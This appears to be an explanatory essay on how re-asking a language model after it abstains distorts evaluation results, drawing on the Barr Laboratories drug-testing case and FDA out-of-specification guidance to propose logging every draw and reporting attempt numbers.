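An evaluator can mistake a difference in stopping rules for a difference between models. Suppose two companies enter the same model in a test on those hundred questions. One company draws once per question and the other draws up to five times. The first gets 68.2 right answers on average and the second gets 78.7, so the second wins by more than ten points if the leaderboard counts only right answers. If the leaderboard also subtracts three points for each wrong answer, the first wins by 55.3 to 44.2. An evaluator whose own script retries abstentions makes a worse mistake, because the model will appear never to admit ignorance.

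Resampling might affect how later models are trained, though this is a conjecture. Developers sometimes train a new model on an older model's answers. If a script re-asked the older model until it answered every question, the hundred questions would yield 100 firm answers, about 16 of them wrong, and no examples of "I don't know". A model trained on this data might learn to guess on hard questions. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on first draws, including abstentions, and another on the re-asked answers, then comparing how often each abstains on new questions.

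### The Barr Laboratories case

Drug makers have long faced a similar temptation. Suppose a batch of tablets must contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount of active ingredient, and a test gives 89%. The laboratory could test again, get 91% and file only the second result.

In 1992 the US government asked a court to make the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories suspend, recall or change many of its products. Judge Wolin's 1993 opinion in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey) describes what a laboratory has to do after a failing result. Wolin rejected the government's position that one unexplained failing result always condemns a batch, calling it "extreme". But he also refused to let a laboratory dismiss a failing result just because a retest passed.

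The analyst and a supervisor first have to investigate by reviewing the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and they write down each step. If they find that the analyst made a mistake, a retest replaces the first result. If they find no cause, more extensive retesting should show whether the result was an anomaly. If the fault lies in the manufacturing, the first result was genuine, and "additional testing alone cannot infuse the product with quality". The laboratory's procedure must also set in advance the point at which testing ends and someone judges the batch.

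Wolin left the number of retests to scientific judgement. In a footnote citing a government inspector, he wrote that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome a failing result, but seven out of eight possibly could. A calculation supports him. If a bad batch passes each test half the time, two retests after a failure both pass 25% of the time, while seven all pass only 0.8% of the time.

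When Barr's investigation was inconclusive, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average passed too. It could therefore release a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91%, which average 90.3%. Wolin ruled that Barr could not rely on this procedure. He accepted Barr's retesting for microbiological tests, which vary much more, provided that the company did not go back to ignoring the first result.

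### What the FDA expects now

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "testing into compliance" for retesting a batch until it passes, and considers the practice unscientific. Its current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is nonbinding but more specific than the court's opinion.

A laboratory should discard a result only after an investigation has clearly established a laboratory cause. It should set the maximum number of retests in a written procedure beforehand and not change that number in response to the results. If it finds no error, it should report every result, passing or failing, and the manufacturer should consider all of them before releasing the batch. Even when the error is obvious and the retest replaces the first result, the laboratory has to keep the original data with an explanation. An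 outside laboratory that cannot explain a failing result should give its customer all the results.

A batch can still pass after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5%, just below the limit, and seven retests give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory, and the product has a good history, the manufacturer might reasonably release the batch.

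The FDA also warns against hiding a failure in an average. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, as do results of 80%, 85% and 105%, so someone who sees only the average cannot tell the two sets apart. The first set tends to confirm the original failure, while the second suggests that the measurements are unreliable.

These rules drew some criticism within the industry. An article in BioPharm International agreed that accepting a batch on one passing result after repeated tests was the most significant abuse of statistics in the field. But it complained that the court's "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's later actions had turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

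### What carries over to models

The most useful rule for re-asking is to find a cause before discarding a result. A time-out is a technical fault, so a program can discard it as long as the program logs the time-out. An "I don't know" belongs in the record even if the next draw gives an answer, because it is not a fault. The FDA treats frequent laboratory errors as a sign of poor training, equipment or care. Similarly, if a tenth of calls time out, the programmer should repair the connection and not just keep retrying.

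The rule against leaving results out of a study also applies to AI evaluations. The government accused Barr of omitting failing results from studies meant to show that its manufacturing processes worked. Wolin held that Barr could leave out only results that an investigation had traced to a mistake by an analyst or operator. Barr had to keep any result that a passing retest had merely cast doubt on. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should keep an abstention in the evaluation unless they can show that a technical failure caused it.

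The comparison fails in other respects. Each retest of a tablet measures the amount of the ingredient, so seven passing results are good evidence that the batch is sound. Seven identical dates after an abstention show only that the model usually gives that date. Unlike a failing result, an abstention gives no value, and the date that follows may be right. A drug maker also wants a particular result, while the user keeps whatever answer comes first.

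Retesting a drug takes an analyst's time, while drawing another answer from a model can cost a fraction of a cent, so re-asking the model is more tempting. But a complete record is also much easier to keep for a model, because software can save every draw automatically.

### A record for one answer

Suppose a program asks a model when a bridge opened, and asks again each time the model abstains. A minimum record for the answer might look like this.

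| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "In what year did the bridge open?" |
| Model and settings | Name, version, provider, temperature, any search tool |
| Date of the draws | 1 December 2026 |
| Stopping rule and cap | Keep the first answer, stop after five draws |
| Outcome of every call, in order | Abstention, time-out, abstention, "1949" |
| Attempt number | 3 |
| Changes to the prompt or model between draws | None |

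The time-out doesn't count towards the attempt number because it returned no response, but the record includes it so that readers can count it if they disagree. A hedge should have its own entry that quotes its wording, so that nobody has to decide later whether "probably 1949" was an answer. If the user switches to another model after two abstentions, the count should continue from two, because restarting it would make the new model's answer look like a first attempt.

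Most readers don't need the whole table. "1949 (third attempt, after two abstentions, limit five)" contains the most important parts.

The record should include the provider because the same model can behave differently on different services. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 100 simple questions about compass directions 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. That model is obsolete, but providers can still change how they run a model without telling users.

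### A record for an evaluation

The attempt number is most useful to a reader who also knows how often the program's third-attempt answers are wrong. The program's owner could estimate this by testing the program on, for example, 400 similar questions with known answers, using the same prompt, model and cap.

| Attempt | Questions asked | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong | Coverage so far | Selective error so far |
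|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 82.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 70 | 14 | 6 | 43% | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 56 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 88.0% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 48 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 89.5% | 11.2% |

The first-draw abstention rate is 25%, and 42 questions remain unanswered after five draws. If the owner published only the final coverage and selective error, a reader given the date 1949 would put its chance of being wrong at 11%. The full table suggests 43% for an answer that came on the third attempt, but there are only 14 such answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 67%. Pooling all the later attempts gives 22 wrong answers out of 58, or 38% (95% interval 27% to 51%). The reader should therefore use a figure near 40% and look the date up if it matters.

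The owner should also state the stopping rule, count refusals and technical failures separately from abstentions, and explain how the test treated hedges. Publishing the outcome of every draw on every question is better still, because others can then work out the results for a different cap. The table already shows that accepting only first draws would give 75% coverage and 6% selective error.

### What evaluation guidance covers

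Current guidance would preserve much of this information, but it doesn't deal with re-asking directly. The most relevant document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The Network advises outside evaluators to keep full logs of a model's inputs and outputs, to record the model version, provider and settings, and to document how many times they ran each question and how they combined the results. It also warns that the number of attempts affects pass@k, a score that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

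The Network accepts that an evaluator may need to change a prompt between runs to reduce refusals. The evaluator should then document each change, the reason for it and its effect. The Network also recommends making such changes on one set of questions and reporting results from another. An evaluator who re-asks could choose the cap in the same way, on questions that don't count towards the published score.

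But the Network defines refusals as responses that result from safeguards, and it gives no guidance on asking again after a model says "I don't know". An evaluator could follow all its advice, keep every abstention in the logs, and still publish only the coverage after five draws.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on similar guidance. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that the draft lets evaluators choose the number of trials per question, suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts would reveal re-asking if they included the discarded draws.

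The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. They point out that of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. Abstentions can follow either pattern too, and the pattern determines whether another draw is likely to produce an answer. The researchers also object that the draft doesn't ask evaluators to record a model's confidence in its own work.

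Testing software can save the draws, but the tester may have to change the settings. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, the Inspect software has one option that logs the raw request and response for every model call, and another, off by default, that logs a warning for each refusal. A tester who lets Inspect retry refusals should switch on both. A tester who wants to re-ask after an ordinary "I don't know" has to write the code for that separately. A trial run on a few questions will show whether the discarded draws appear in the log.

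### Checking an answer without a record

The best way to check a single answer is to look it up. If a local archive has the bridge's opening date, nobody needs to reconstruct how the program got 1949. Other checks are useful when there is nothing to look up or when a supplier has delivered thousands of answers.

The first step is to ask the supplier for any logs it may have. In the Barr case, Wolin required the company to explain any gap in the series of batches it studied, and a customer can ask about missing draws in the same way. The number of calls on the model provider's bill gives an independent check. In the hundred-question example, a cap of five draws per question leads to about 175 calls on average, compared with 100 for a single draw per question. Some of the extra calls could be retries after time-outs, but the supplier should be able to show that.

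If there are no logs, the customer can ask the model the same question 20 more times, each time in a fresh context, and count the abstentions. If the model never abstains, the true abstention rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model that abstains 14% of the time has a 5% chance of answering 20 times in a row. Sixty tries without an abstention would lower that limit to about 5%. If the model abstains on 16 of the 20 tries, the true rate is probably between 56% and 94%.

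Sixteen abstentions in 20 fresh draws don't prove that the supplier re-asked, since the model might have answered on the first draw by luck. But the customer may not need to know, because the attempt number matters mainly as evidence of whether the question is hard for the model, and the fresh draws are much better evidence of that. In the hundred-question example, a question with 16 abstentions is almost certainly one of the hard ones, so its answer has a 50% chance of being wrong whichever draw it came from.

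One fresh draw is a much weaker check. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models 20 times each, at several temperatures, and used a model to sort the responses into refusals, partial help and full compliance. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model tested, the category changed at least once. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from all 20 only 92.5% of the time. These were safety refusals, so the figures may not apply to abstentions. Some of the changes came from the sorting model, so anyone who uses a model to count abstentions should also read a sample of the responses.

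A customer can also test the supplier directly. Suppose the customer finds three questions on which the model abstains 80% of the time and sends them to the supplier. A system that samples the model once per question will answer all three only 0.8% of the time, while one that resamples until it gets an answer, up to five times, will do so 30% of the time. Answers to all three are therefore good evidence that the supplier re-asks, uses a different prompt or gives the model a search tool, and the customer can then ask which.

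Reported coverage is a similar clue for a whole batch. GPT-5-mini answered only 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained only the question. A company that reports 95% coverage with that model on that test must have done something else. If it added a search tool, the answers may be better than the model's own. If it told the model to guess, most of the extra answers are probably wrong.

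An easier set of questions can raise coverage without any re-asking. In the hundred-question example, a single draw covers 72.5%, but it would cover about 90% if only seven of the questions were hard. The customer should therefore take a sample of the supplier's own questions and draw once for each. With 100 questions and an expected coverage of 72.5%, the result would rarely fall outside 64% to 81% by chance, so a supplier who answered 90 of the same questions should explain the difference.

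All these tests work only if the customer can use the same model version, prompt and settings. Providers change and withdraw models, so an answer from a year ago may be impossible to check this way.

### When a full record is too much

Someone who regenerates an answer during a pub quiz doesn't need to document it. They saw every answer, nobody else relies on the one they chose, and a mistake would do little harm. Documentation also has drawbacks, because full logs can contain private information and readers soon stop noticing a label that appears on every answer.

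The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey heard a similar objection. Barr argued that how thoroughly a company investigates a failure should depend on how serious it is, while the government wanted a full report every time. Judge Wolin largely agreed with Barr that a full investigation isn't always necessary, but he required at least a short written one after every failing result.

A program that re-asks a model can follow the same compromise by saving the attempt number and a one-letter code for each draw's outcome. These take up a few bytes and contain no private text. The program needs to show the attempt number only when that number is above one and the answer goes to someone who didn't see the earlier draws. The full record is worth keeping where an error would have serious consequences, as in a court filing or a published evaluation.

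Low-stakes answers can also end up in more serious uses. A company might have a model sort complaints for an internal chart, re-asking it whenever it abstains, and a year later use those labels to train the system that answers customers. By then, the abstentions are lost unless the program saved them.
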